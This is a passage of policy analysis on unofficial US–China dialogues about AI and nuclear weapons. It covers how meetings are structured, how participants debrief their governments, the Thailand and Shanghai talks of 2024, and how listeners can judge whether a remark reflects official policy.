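Systematic comparisons of Track II and Track 1.5 are rare. In *Unofficial international conflict resolution*, Nan, Druckman and Horr (2009) compared 24 initiatives on seven variables, using a statistical method that places similar cases close together. The Track 1.5 initiatives were distinct from the Track II ones, and each type split into initiatives focused on process and initiatives with more diverse goals. This supports treating the two formats as different practices, but it doesn't show in which one people speak more freely.

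In *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia*, Longhini and Zimmerman (2021) say that participants mostly state policy in official talks and mostly discuss it in Track II, while Track 1.5 combines public statements with private discussion. They argue that a dialogue works best when it balances informality, the type of talk and access to people in power.

Longhini and Zimmerman studied the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, two large and successful events that feature public speeches. Without unsuccessful cases, it is hard to tell why these two succeeded, and a closed meeting of 20 AI experts may work quite differently. They also count talks that officials attend in an unofficial capacity as Track II, while this reference calls such talks Track 1.5, so their categories don't match those of other studies.

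A broader review, USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues*, says that some of the evidence on what makes dialogues effective is dubious and that evidence on other aspects is missing. Organisers of AI talks could easily collect some themselves by putting the same question to the same people in one session with officials and another without, and asking for anonymous written answers after each.

### Sessions with and without officials

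The obvious remedy is to divide the meeting. Participants first talk among themselves, then officials join to hear a summary that doesn't name speakers and to answer questions.

Having officials leave the room helps participants speak freely only if the officials are the reason they hold back. Some participants will still be under instructions, and colleagues who might report a remark will still be listening. Some delegations consist entirely of people from government institutes. According to Kraft's postscript in the RSIS book, two leading figures in CSCAP, Jawhar Hassan and Ralph Cossa, conceded in 2009 that such institutes led many of its member committees.

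Dividing the meeting can also be awkward if only one side has brought officials. At the Beijing dialogue in August 2026, a session without officials would probably have excluded only Chinese participants, including people from the party department hosting the event.

If the group spends the private session agreeing on a summary, the officials will hear the compromise but not the disagreement behind it, which may be what they most needed to know. Organisers can ask the group to present at least one point it could not agree on.

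Another option is to hold an unofficial meeting directly before or after an official one. Indonesian officials suggested this in 2007 for the working groups of CSCAP and the ASEAN Regional Forum, to give the two more chances to exchange ideas. Kraft called involving CSCAP even more closely with an official body a "curious response" to the autonomy dilemma. If the unofficial meeting comes first, participants may well start writing for the officials they are about to meet.

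Guest and colleagues recommend small working groups for when the main group is deadlocked, but such groups could also help cautious people speak, because fewer people would hear them. If each group had only one person from each country, no participant would have a colleague present who might report them. But some Chinese participants could not accept this if their employer requires a colleague to be present whenever they meet foreigners.

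The easiest remedy is free time. Longhini and Zimmerman recommend leaving gaps in the schedule so that participants can build relationships, and the Shangri-La Dialogue typically sets aside at least one of its three days for private meetings. Two people on a walk can say things they wouldn't say at the table. But the organiser then has no record of the conversation, and the rest of the group may never learn that it took place.

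## Reporting back to governments after a meeting

When no officials attend a meeting, governments mostly rely on a debrief to learn what happened. Organisers told Founders Pledge, which has funded several dialogues with China, that each delegation expects the other to brief its own officials afterwards, though this agreement is usually unspoken. Participants may therefore have very different ideas about who will write the report, which office will read it and whether it will name them.

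### The Thailand dialogue of May 2024

In May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand to discuss how armed forces should test weapons that use AI. Before leaving, two of the Americans described their plans to a DefenseScoop reporter and asked the reporter to hold the story, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, until the dialogue was over. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous.

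The series began to cover AI in about 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to discuss broad principles, and the Americans used invented scenarios to draw them into practical detail. In one role-play, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to hit the other country's plane and kill the pilot. The participants soon recognised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness.

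In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing, including how to investigate an accident. Neither country was likely to let the other's government lead an investigation into its weapons, so each needed some other reason to trust that its rival had found and fixed the cause before using the weapon again.

Before the trip, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices to discuss its plans. It was due to meet them again afterwards to go over the results. The article appeared too early to report whether the second meeting took place or what the Pentagon learned.

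The former official also described a much less formal method, which was to "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese participants would do the same. The official assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

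This attitude is sensible for a message that the Americans want Beijing to hear, but less reassuring for a participant who has criticised their own government over dinner.

The discussions probably led to a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed that December. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 22 practices that the experts had discussed for nearly two years. One is that governments should consider standards for investigating serious incidents, the problem the former official had described in May. INHR published the full paper. Founders Pledge says that INHR was an organiser of talks that it had funded, and that the former official took part in them. If this is the same text, Pentagon officials could read the group's conclusions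 seven months after Thailand.

### From the meeting room to the ministry

There seems to be no standard procedure for debriefs, but a reasonable first step would be for the chair to use the last session to ask the delegations to agree on what they will tell their governments. They could agree, for example, to report the substance of the discussion but no names. The Chatham House Rule already allows this, but some participants may not realise that "using" what they heard includes reporting it to a ministry.

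Each delegation should compare notes on the evening after the meeting or on the journey home. Founders Pledge calls this a "hotwash" and recommends it as a protection against disinformation. A delegation may find, for example, that two of its members heard opposite claims about Chinese military AI. Participants should first write down conversations from outside the formal sessions, since nobody else has a record of them. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the sessions and speak more candidly elsewhere.

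Participants can give officials an oral debrief within a week of the meeting. It works best with two people, one who knows the officials and one who understands the technology. A retired diplomat can get the appointment but may not be able to explain why Chinese engineers disliked a particular test. Participants can send a memorandum a week or two later, once the officials' questions have shown what they care about. If official talks are about to start, getting the main points to the negotiators before they leave matters more than the order.

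Each side normally reports to its own government separately. This lets participants assess the other delegation frankly, but the two governments may receive accounts that don't match. The organisers can reduce this risk by jointly writing a one-page summary of what the group agreed and disagreed on, which each side attaches to its own report.

Leaving out names does not always protect a speaker. If only one retired Chinese admiral attended, "a retired Chinese admiral" identifies that person. The participant reporting back should use the vaguest description that is still useful, such as "a Chinese participant with military experience", and only if at least two or three people at the meeting fit it. If an official later asks privately who it was, the participant has to decline to answer, because the rule against identifying speakers covers that conversation too.

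Translation also needs care. At the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue in October 2025, participants noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. An American who reports that the Chinese want to discuss "AI security" could send the message to a cyber defence office even though the speaker was worried about accidents. Including the original word in the report can help avoid this confusion.

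### A conversation, a memorandum or agreed recommendations

Briefing officials in a private conversation is fast and lets them ask about anything unclear. In 2023, former American officials briefed the White House National Security Council after meeting Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, according to NBC News. The Biden administration knew about the talks but did not direct them. A spoken briefing can also include doubts and impressions that participants would not want to put in writing. However, an official who hears something useful informally may never pass it on, or may repeat it without the qualifications.

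A confidential memorandum can go to several offices and remains available after the official who received it has moved on. The author has to choose words carefully, which usually improves the report. But a memorandum is easier to leak than a conversation, and once an American agency holds it, someone may request it under freedom of information law. Participants should write it assuming that the other delegation could one day read it.

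The third form is a set of recommendations that both delegations agree on and address to both governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue of October 2025 ended with one, a consensus agreement that covered chips, AI, wireless networks and official contacts. On AI, the participants asked the governments to:

- agree not to carry out cyber attacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
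- start official talks on safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work in both countries
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts

They also wanted the governments to formally link Track II to official talks in 2026, and suggested that unofficial experts could give negotiators working on 6G networks a "technical menu".

Both governments received the same text, so neither delegation could exaggerate what the other had accepted. The agreement lists the delegates but attributes remarks only to a national side or to everyone. A few of these remarks would still be useful to an official preparing for trade talks. For example, the American side recognised that Chinese controls on rare earths affected the US chip and defence industries, and the Chinese side acknowledged that the controls could reduce China's market share.

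Most of the agreement is less revealing. "Both sides agreed" could mean that everyone was enthusiastic or that the last objector gave in reluctantly. Readers can't tell who first suggested the promise on cyber attacks, how much resistance it met or which proposals failed. The agreement also took time to finish. It mentions a TikTok deal that the governments reached after the dialogue, so the delegations must have kept editing after the meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea while the participants were still in Beijing, so the participants could have briefed the presidents' advisers in time for that meeting only by phone.

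Organisers can use all three forms for the same meeting, with a conversation for the urgent points, a memorandum for the disagreements, and an agreed text for the proposals that participants are willing to defend in public.

### A model debrief note

The following invented note is about the imaginary dialogue on AI and crisis management from an earlier section, which was planned for 14–15 June 2027. In this example, eight Americans and ten Chinese experts met in Singapore.

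*To the Treasury Department's AI dialogue staff, with a copy to the State Department's arms control bureau. 21 June 2027. We have left out names under the rules of the meeting. Please ask us before passing this on.*

| Remark | How many people made it | Our inference |
|---|---|---|
| An alert system should cover a developer losing control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. | Four of the ten Chinese participants supported this and one objected. The others did not comment. | China may accept a broad definition of an incident. Moderate confidence, because three of the four work at the same institute. |
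| A direct line is unnecessary, since embassies can pass on alerts. | One Chinese participant, twice, reading from notes. | This may be a prepared position. Low confidence. Worth asking about in the official talks. |
| American companies would wait for their lawyers before reporting an incident. | Two of the eight Americans. Nobody disagreed. | Beijing will probably hear this and may doubt an American promise of quick alerts. |
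| Nobody mentioned chip export controls. | Not applicable. | None. The organisers had kept the subject off the agenda. |

If a report lists remarks and inferences in separate columns, an official who knows more than the reporter can reject an inference and still use the remark. Reporters who record how many people expressed a view are less likely to write "the Chinese think", which often means that one person said something memorable. How much authority a speaker had needs a separate assessment.

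Participants who report back can easily forget to include what their own side said. The other government will hear about it anyway, and their own officials, if not told, may be surprised when a Chinese negotiator brings it up.

Some remarks are hard to report fairly. During one session in the series that later met in Thailand, a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level for weapons and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" The former official who told DefenseScoop about it thought the participant might have been joking. A debrief should quote the remark, attribute it to one participant, and note that it may have been a joke. It should not present the remark as China's view of acceptable risk, but it should include it so that officials are warned how badly such discussions can go.

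### Reporting to a sponsor

If a government pays for a dialogue, its officials will expect something in return. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, has run talks with China, India and Pakistan, mostly on nuclear issues. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, funded these talks for over a decade, including two series with China, one usually held in Beijing and the other usually in Hawaii.

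Christopher Twomey, who led the Hawaii series with Michael Glosney, said they worked with State and Defense Department officials responsible for both the region and the subject to make sure the talks were useful to them. Paul Kapur, who led the talks with India, said "we try to inform the policy side as much as we can". The school's account doesn't describe the written reports the agency received, but officials evidently influenced the meetings as well as hearing about them afterward.

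When a government sponsors a meeting, somebody in government has a reason to read the report, which private organisers often can't count on. But the organiser also has a reason to make the results sound worthwhile. Feroz Khan, who led the school's work with Pakistan, admitted that a day of dialogue might yield only one or two important points. An organiser seeking to renew a grant may find it hard to submit a report that short.

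Participants should know who is paying and what the sponsor will receive. The Chinese experts who came to Hawaii were guests of a programme whose American leaders worked for a Navy institution, so the Pentagon's interest is unlikely to have surprised them. An AI dialogue would be more likely to cause resentment if a government funded it but the invitation named only a think tank. Organisers can avoid this by naming the sponsor on the invitation and agreeing in the grant that reports will leave out participants' names.

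### How Chinese participants report

In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote that the two think tanks in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept their governments informed of progress. Both work with the Chinese participant, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which met the Americans about twice a year. Xiao and Zhu don't name the departments or describe the reports, but they present reporting by both sides as an ordinary part of Track II.

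Chinese research institutes also commonly write *neican* ("internal reference") reports, short papers restricted to officials. A leader who finds one interesting may write a comment on it, known as a *pishi*, which can prompt other offices to act. Many institutes treat such a comment as a mark of success, so a scholar whose employer gives no credit for foreign contacts may still benefit from writing a report about them. This incentive probably favours short reports with a clear recommendation over careful accounts of what participants couldn't agree on. Xiao and Zhu don't mention whether any of the center's summaries took this form.

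A participant may also have to report through their employer. The Shanghai university rules described earlier, for instance, require scholars to account for each official trip after they return. The same meeting could therefore produce a summary from the host institute, a travel report in a university file and a private account to an old colleague at the foreign ministry. If someone in the delegation works for an intelligence service, that person will report on the meeting too. These accounts may have different readers and may disagree, so an American who wants Beijing to hear something accurately should give the Chinese organisers a short written version of it.

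### Choosing the right office

In both capitals, the officials who understand advanced AI often can't make decisions about it. Asia Society's mid-2026 paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the government's largest group of specialists in testing AI models works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can't license a model or stop its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue with China, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and he has only a small staff for it.

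The table gives the likeliest readers for different findings, based mainly on the Asia Society's account.

| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| How to test advanced models | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes, which lack formal authority |
| AI-enabled cyber attacks | Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration, public security and state security ministries |
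| Nuclear or biological misuse | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Cyberspace Administration, which guided a national framework that covers these risks |
| Military accidents and escalation | State Department's arms control bureau, Pentagon policy office | Foreign ministry's arms control officials, the armed forces |
| Agenda for the official talks | Treasury | Commerce and foreign ministries |

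Suppose participants learn that Chinese laboratories might accept a common test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI could judge whether the test was any good, and the Treasury could put it on the agenda. If the participants tell only CAISI, the idea may stay there as a technical note. If they tell only the Treasury, its staff may not know whether to take it seriously. The participants would do better to brief both and tell each that the other has the information.

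CAISI may have the most to learn from reports on these meetings. The Asia Society found that US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international conferences that both attended.

Chinese participants face a similar problem. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks and relies heavily on outside experts, so scholars would naturally report to it. But it has little technical capacity and can't direct the ministries that manage the industry. The Asia Society expects warnings from the Cyberspace Administration to reach the top leadership faster, because Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, oversees that agency. If that is right, news of an AI threat could reach Xi sooner than a reassuring account of an unofficial dialogue.

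### Research on whether reports make a difference

Scholars of peacemaking use "transfer" for the movement of ideas and information from unofficial talks into government decisions. Esra Çuhadar's *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (2009) compares four initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians, on water and on Jerusalem. Organisers relied mainly on inviting influential people to achieve transfer. The initiatives affected the process of negotiation, for instance through what people learned, more than its outcome. They affected an outcome only once, when the organisers had a good strategy, the negotiators were open to outside information and political leaders were willing to act.

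Transfer also suffered when people and ideas from the talks reached one side's negotiators more than the other's. This is a concern for US–China dialogues where only the Chinese side has officials in the room, as probably happened in Beijing in August 2026. A good American debrief could partly correct the imbalance.

In a broader study, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004, interviewed 19 organisers and other practitioners, and held workshops with 20 more. Practitioners' favourite strategy was again to choose the "right" participants, but most had only vague ideas about how those people would influence decisions, and few showed much interest in how the official process worked. They also disagreed on whom to invite. One favoured only senior figures, another technical experts with political connections, and a third journalists,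 but nobody had tested these theories.

Direct contact with official negotiators and mediators seemed to work better, as did bringing participants from the unofficial talks into the negotiations, often as advisers. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem passed its ideas to the American mediators before and during the 2000 Camp David summit, and they tried some of them in the negotiations. For AI dialogues, this suggests spending less effort on recruiting prestigious guests and more on finding out who is drafting the agenda for the next official round.

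Sometimes even a good debrief can't influence official talks because those talks have stalled. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, a report for UN Women, studied Yemen and Syria through 31 interviews and workshops with 25 people. They found that transfer to the official talks had largely failed, mainly because the talks had stalled. Poor communication and weak coordination between organisers made the problem worse. Practitioners reported some successes but gave few details and were often cynical about them.

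Similarly, during the 28 months without formal AI talks, American and Chinese experts could still brief officials, but those officials had no negotiation in which to use the results. A written record was especially valuable then, because the officials who eventually needed the results might not have been the ones briefed.

Officials may also be unreceptive. Cynthia Chataway used interviews to study US diplomats' attitudes to Track II in a 1998 article. According to Jones, opinions had changed little since the early 1980s, when many of Joseph Montville's colleagues in the Foreign Service thought unofficial dialogues were irrelevant and others considered them a nuisance. This research is old, and the Pentagon officials who met the Thailand team were evidently willing to listen, but an official may accept a memorandum without wanting it.

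These studies rely mostly on what organisers and participants remember, and they concern violent conflicts with very different politics. They are better evidence of how transfer fails than of how often it succeeds.

### When an administration changes

Informal debriefs depend on experts having former colleagues who are still in government. After the 2024 US election, the channel that had produced the Geneva talks disappeared, along with the State Department's special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Asia Society attributes the channel's disappearance mainly to its reliance on diplomats and White House staff without technical capacity or authority over AI. Experts who had briefed those officials had to start again with people who might not know them or might distrust anyone with ties to the previous administration.

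Turnover can be fast even within an administration. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as head of CAISI. An organiser who had arranged to brief Burns would have needed to find another contact.

Access can change on the other side too. USIP's *Track II Diplomacy* describes how Americans had more opportunities to meet influential Iranians unofficially when Mohammad Khatami was president of Iran, from 1997 to 2005. The main Iranian host was often the foreign ministry's think tank. An American delegation that depends on a single well-connected institute in Beijing should expect its access to rise and fall with the institute's standing.

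Career officials usually stay longer than political appointees, so it helps to brief both. Delegations can also include people from both American parties. Founders Pledge thinks some Track II dialogues lean slightly liberal and suggests supporting ones with right-leaning participants, which should make it easier to find someone a new Republican administration will meet. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had lasted through two US administrations by early 2024, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, so a dialogue can survive a change of president, though its participants may lose the conversations with US officials that made it useful to Washington.

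### The fear of becoming an informant

Some participants dislike debriefs because they don't want to spy on people who trusted them, and others worry that colleagues will see them as spies. An article in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public officials, warns that outside organisers who act as agents for someone else soon become known as untrustworthy and can't continue in the role.

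Participants can report the discussion to a government and still take part honestly if everyone knows they will report it. A participant becomes an informant by secretly taking instructions from officials on what to find out, or by passing on what people said in confidence. For example, a participant can tell the Pentagon that several Chinese experts doubted a proposed test, but it would be a betrayal to add that one of them was drinking heavily, had money problems or despised the party secretary at work.

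It is less clear what participants should report when people reveal things without meaning to. Founders Pledge notes that participants can learn from who attends, who defers to whom, and facial expressions. It says it doesn't want to facilitate spying or the transfer of non-public information, but wants rivals to judge each other's intentions more accurately. For example, reporting that the Chinese engineers deferred to a retired general is useful and fairly harmless, but listing which engineers seemed unhappy about it could help an intelligence service recruit them.

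The consequences are probably worse for Chinese participants, since a leaked American note might lead to questions about whether they revealed a state secret or failed to get an approval. American participants could face suspicion too, particularly if a member of Congress learned that the Americans' remarks had reached Beijing through Chinese intelligence.

Before a debrief, a participant can ask who will attend and where the notes will go. If an intelligence officer wants to come, the participant can refuse or limit the conversation to the written summary. Officials may also ask the participant to help them at the next meeting, for example by finding out which laboratory a Chinese professor advises. A participant who agrees should tell the organiser, who may well invite someone else instead.

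## Participants who inform a state but do not speak for it

Even an honest debrief can leave officials unsure whose view they are reading. If a Chinese scholar says at an AI dialogue that Beijing would let foreign experts check how its laboratories test their models, this may be the scholar's own belief. It may also be a position the scholar's institute has published for years, or something a friend at the foreign ministry said. Or an official may have asked the scholar to raise the idea to see how the Americans react. The scholar's words would be the same in each case, and the scholar may have good reasons not to explain where they came from.

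Speakers can also find it hard to separate their government's position from their own views, and one answer can easily contain both. In *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by American and Chinese veterans of talks on nuclear weapons, Roberts (2020) writes that experts from both countries sometimes struggle with how far to present the "party line" and how far to give their own opinion.

### Who these participants are

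Retired diplomats are the most familiar type. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, was the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre that holds the AI talks with Brookings. She no longer speaks for the foreign ministry, but she knows how its officials think and whom to call. Retired diplomats may also still hold other official posts. Until 2023, Fu was a vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature.

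Scholars at state-linked institutes are harder to classify. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that the main Chinese partners in the nuclear talks were two think tanks, one affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other with the foreign ministry. Such an affiliation suggests which part of the government a scholar hears from, but it doesn't show that anyone there approved a particular remark.

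People with university posts may also have extensive experience in government. Yao Yunzhu, who wrote one of the papers in Roberts' collection, retired from the PLA as a major general in 2016 and joined the academic committee of the same Tsinghua centre. Li Bin, another contributor, is a professor at Tsinghua who used to direct the arms control division of a Chinese nuclear weapons institute. A participant list that gave only "Tsinghua University" for either of them would omit this background, which is what a listener most needs to know about them.

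Former American officials create the same difficulty for Chinese listeners. Roberts was responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, then became director of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. He stresses that his views are personal, and they probably are, but a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether that is true. Many other former officials sit on advisory boards, hold security clearances or expect to return to government.

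Staff of AI companies represent neither state, although they may have a company position to defend. If an American engineer says that her company would report a dangerous model within hours, she may be expressing her own hope, describing a written policy or repeating a public relations message. None of these commits Washington. Leading Chinese AI staff have needed official approval to travel abroad since 2026, so an engineer's presence at a meeting in Singapore shows that someone approved the trip, but it is poor evidence that anyone told the engineer what to say.

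### Unequal ties at Pugwash

Listeners at the Pugwash conferences faced this problem throughout the Cold War, and it differed between the two sides. The Soviet participants had closer ties to government, a point for which Guest and colleagues cite the historian Fabian Lüscher. Lüscher describes the early Soviet group's overlapping loyalties to the Communist Party and to fellow scientists. A Soviet physicist could therefore be defending Moscow's position and trying to solve a problem with a colleague in the same conversation.

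The meaning of an unexpected remark depended on who made it. A Soviet scientist who departed from the official position probably either had approval from someone in Moscow or was taking a risk. An American who departed from Washington's position was quite likely just disagreeing with it, as American professors often do. If they assumed the other side worked like their own, Americans might underrate an authorised Soviet hint, and Soviets might mistake an independent American for a government messenger.

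Some of the Americans were less independent than they looked. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, was already on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee when he attended the 1960 Moscow conference. The State Department was still discreetly briefing American participants under President Johnson. Soviet listeners would sometimes have been right to suspect that an American was passing on Washington's concerns.

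The listener needs to know how close the speaker is to their government on the subject being discussed at the time of the meeting, not just which delegation is closer to its government.

### The Shanghai talks of March 2024

In March 2024, Chinese participants without an official mandate gave Americans assurances about nuclear weapons and Taiwan. About half a dozen Americans, including former officials, met for two days at a Shanghai hotel with a Chinese delegation that included scholars, analysts and several former PLA officers. David Santoro, head of the Honolulu research institute Pacific Forum, organised the American side. The Reuters story *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (Torode, Doyle and Chen, 2024) made the talks public that June.

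The Shanghai meeting revived the Pentagon-funded nuclear talks that were held 22 times in Beijing and Hawaii between 2004 and 2019. Those earlier talks were Track 1.5 because serving officials attended them, while the Shanghai meeting was Track II.

The Americans said they were worried that China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. According to Santoro, the Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win such a war with conventional weapons alone. They also said China still held to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and to "minimal deterrence", keeping only enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Santoro quoted them as saying, "we are not interested in reaching nuclear parity with you, let alone superiority".

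Reuters summarised this as a statement that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan, but the words Santoro quoted are narrower. The Americans had asked what China might do if it faced defeat, and the Chinese answered that it would not be defeated. Chinese officials could believe that and still have plans to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider using them if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule, and the quoted reply does not contradict this. The published assurance doesn't cover what China would do if it were losing, though the delegates may have said more in the room.

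The public account also comes only from the American side. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another American delegate, confirmed Santoro's description. Members of the Chinese delegation did not respond to Reuters.

The two Americans reported the assurances without vouching for them. Santoro summed up the Chinese position as "business as usual, you guys are exaggerating", and both men said that the Chinese had not discussed the details of China's nuclear modernisation. Morris recalled that one Chinese delegate cited studies finding that an American strike could still destroy too many weapons for China to retaliate. That remark is in some tension with the message that nothing had changed, because it is an argument for building more weapons. Santoro described "frustrations" on both sides, but the delegations wanted to continue and were planning more talks for 2025. The Americans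 were preparing a confidential report for their government.

The State Department told Reuters that it had known about the meeting but had not taken part. A spokesperson called Track II talks potentially "beneficial" but said they could not replace negotiations in which people speak authoritatively, because Chinese officials often tightly compartmentalize such subjects. This objection is strong because a retired Chinese officer could sincerely give an assurance without having seen the current war plans.

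Beijing neither confirmed nor disowned the assurances. Its defence ministry did not respond to Reuters. When a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, on 21 June whether the talks had happened, he replied, "I will not comment on China-US Track II talks," according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 21, 2024* (2024). Confirming the assurances would have given the scholars' words official weight, while disowning them would have suggested that China might threaten Taiwan with nuclear weapons after all.

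Washington could not easily check the assurances with Chinese officials. The two governments had held one round of nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and by May 2024 China had not responded to the American proposals. On 17 July, less than a month after the Reuters story, Lin announced that China was holding off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

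### How much one remark should change a listener's mind

A rough calculation can help listeners avoid reading too much or too little into a remark. For example, a Chinese scholar might say that Beijing would let foreign experts check its laboratories' testing, and an American listener would want to know whether an official asked someone to raise the idea. The numbers below are invented.

Before the meeting, the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that Chinese officials are floating this idea. If they are, the chance that the scholar will mention it is 60%. If they aren't, it is still 10%, because scholars have ideas of their own. The remark is therefore six times as likely if the idea is official.

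Out of 1,000 such meetings, officials would be floating the idea in 200, and the scholar would mention it in 120 of those. The scholar would also mention it in 80 of the other 800. The listener would therefore hear the remark in 200 meetings, 120 of them ones where officials are floating the idea, so hearing it raises the probability that they are from 20% to 60%.

Suppose a second Chinese participant, who has had no contact with the first, then says the same thing. The same percentages apply to the remaining 200 meetings. The second speaker repeats the idea in 72 of the 120 where it is official and in 8 of the 80 where it isn't. Both speakers therefore express the idea in 80 meetings, and it is official in 72 of them, so the probability is now 90%.

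This works only if the two speakers are independent. If they both read the same paper before the trip, the second would probably repeat the idea whether or not officials were behind it. In the table, the assumed chance that such a speaker repeats the idea is 95% if officials were behind it and 90% if they were not.

| What the listener hears | Chance that officials are floating the idea |
|---|---|
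| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One speaker raises it | 60% |
| A second, independent speaker also raises it | 90% |
| A second, independent speaker has the chance to raise it and doesn't | 40% |
| A second speaker repeats the same briefing | 61% |

The fourth row is easy to forget. A reporter who lists only an idea's supporters will make the idea look more official than it is. In the invented debrief note in the previous section, five other people said nothing, and three of the four Chinese supporters of a broad definition of an AI incident worked at the same institute, which makes the four closer to two independent voices than to four.

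Members of the same delegation are rarely independent of one another. They travel together, often prepare together, and may have had to clear their remarks with the same office. A better second speaker is someone from another institute, at a different dialogue a month or two later.

Matching remarks show that the speakers share a source, which is useful if the listener can identify it. At a Track II meeting in Beijing in late 2019, Chinese academics and analysts made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated comments" about American military activity in Asia. Colleagues from one institute might sound alike because they work together. If people from several institutes sound alike, official guidance is more likely, though they may also have talked to each other before the meeting.

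The hardest number to estimate is how much more likely the remark is if officials are behind it, and nobody seems to have measured this for any real dialogue. If the scholar had a 30% chance of raising the idea unprompted, instead of 10%, the first remark would raise the probability to only 33%. A listener learns almost nothing from a remark that repeats a well-known official position. China has promised since the 1960s not to use nuclear weapons first, and its participants in Shanghai would almost certainly have repeated the promise whether or not the leadership had quietly changed its plans.

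Officials may float an idea only to find out how the Americans respond, so even a 90% chance that they are floating one doesn't mean they are 90% likely to accept it.

### Mistakes in both directions

The nuclear talks show how listeners can mistake expert opinion for policy. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many Chinese participants told the Americans that they would recommend official nuclear talks to Beijing. The organisers were ready to draft an agenda, but Beijing kept refusing. Roberts writes that the Communist Party had rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its experts, and one Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

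The Americans learned hardly anything about the leadership from each additional speaker who agreed. The speakers were experts who valued such talks, some to reduce nuclear risks and others to gain another forum for criticising American weapons, and they would have said so with or without official encouragement. Observers of AI dialogues could also mistake agreement among experts for a sign of official views. Scientists who attend meetings on catastrophic risk mostly agree that the risk is serious, but their agreement is weak evidence of what either government will do.

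Listeners can also dismiss a real signal as a talking point. For years Chinese participants complained about American missile defences, which they said could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. They warned that China might have to build up its forces in response, and several added that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford to. Listeners could easily have taken this as one more complaint, especially since the same people kept saying that China had no interest in parity.

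In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in western China. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) reports estimates of about 600 Chinese warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030. The United States had about 1,770 deployed in 2023, so the assurance about parity may still prove true. But the warning of a build-up better predicted what happened next. This doesn't show that missile defence caused the build-up, since Chinese leaders may have wanted a larger force anyway and found the complaint convenient.

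American participants recorded these warnings, and Santoro and Gromoll reported them in detail before anyone published evidence of the silos. But Roberts found that American policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed.

How sure an official needs to be depends on what the official plans to do. Suppose that missing a real opening would be ten times as bad as the effort and embarrassment of asking Chinese negotiators about an idea. Asking is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the opening is real, so the 60% in the example is more than enough. Officials can therefore follow up on far more remarks than they believe. But relaxing a military alert because of the same remark could be disastrous if the listener had misunderstood, so even 90% might be too low.

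### Stating one's role

Guest and colleagues' advice that participants should know the limits of each other's influence is easy to accept, but a job title doesn't reveal those limits. A participant could say something like this at the first session:

*"I left the Pentagon in 2023. I still advise it a few days a month on testing, and I have no role in China policy. Two officials told me last week what worries them about this subject. I'll tell them afterwards what we discussed, without names."*

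This statement takes twenty seconds and answers most of what a Chinese listener would want to know. The speaker separates the subject they have recent knowledge of from those they are guessing about, and admits to the pre-brief, which people tend to leave out.

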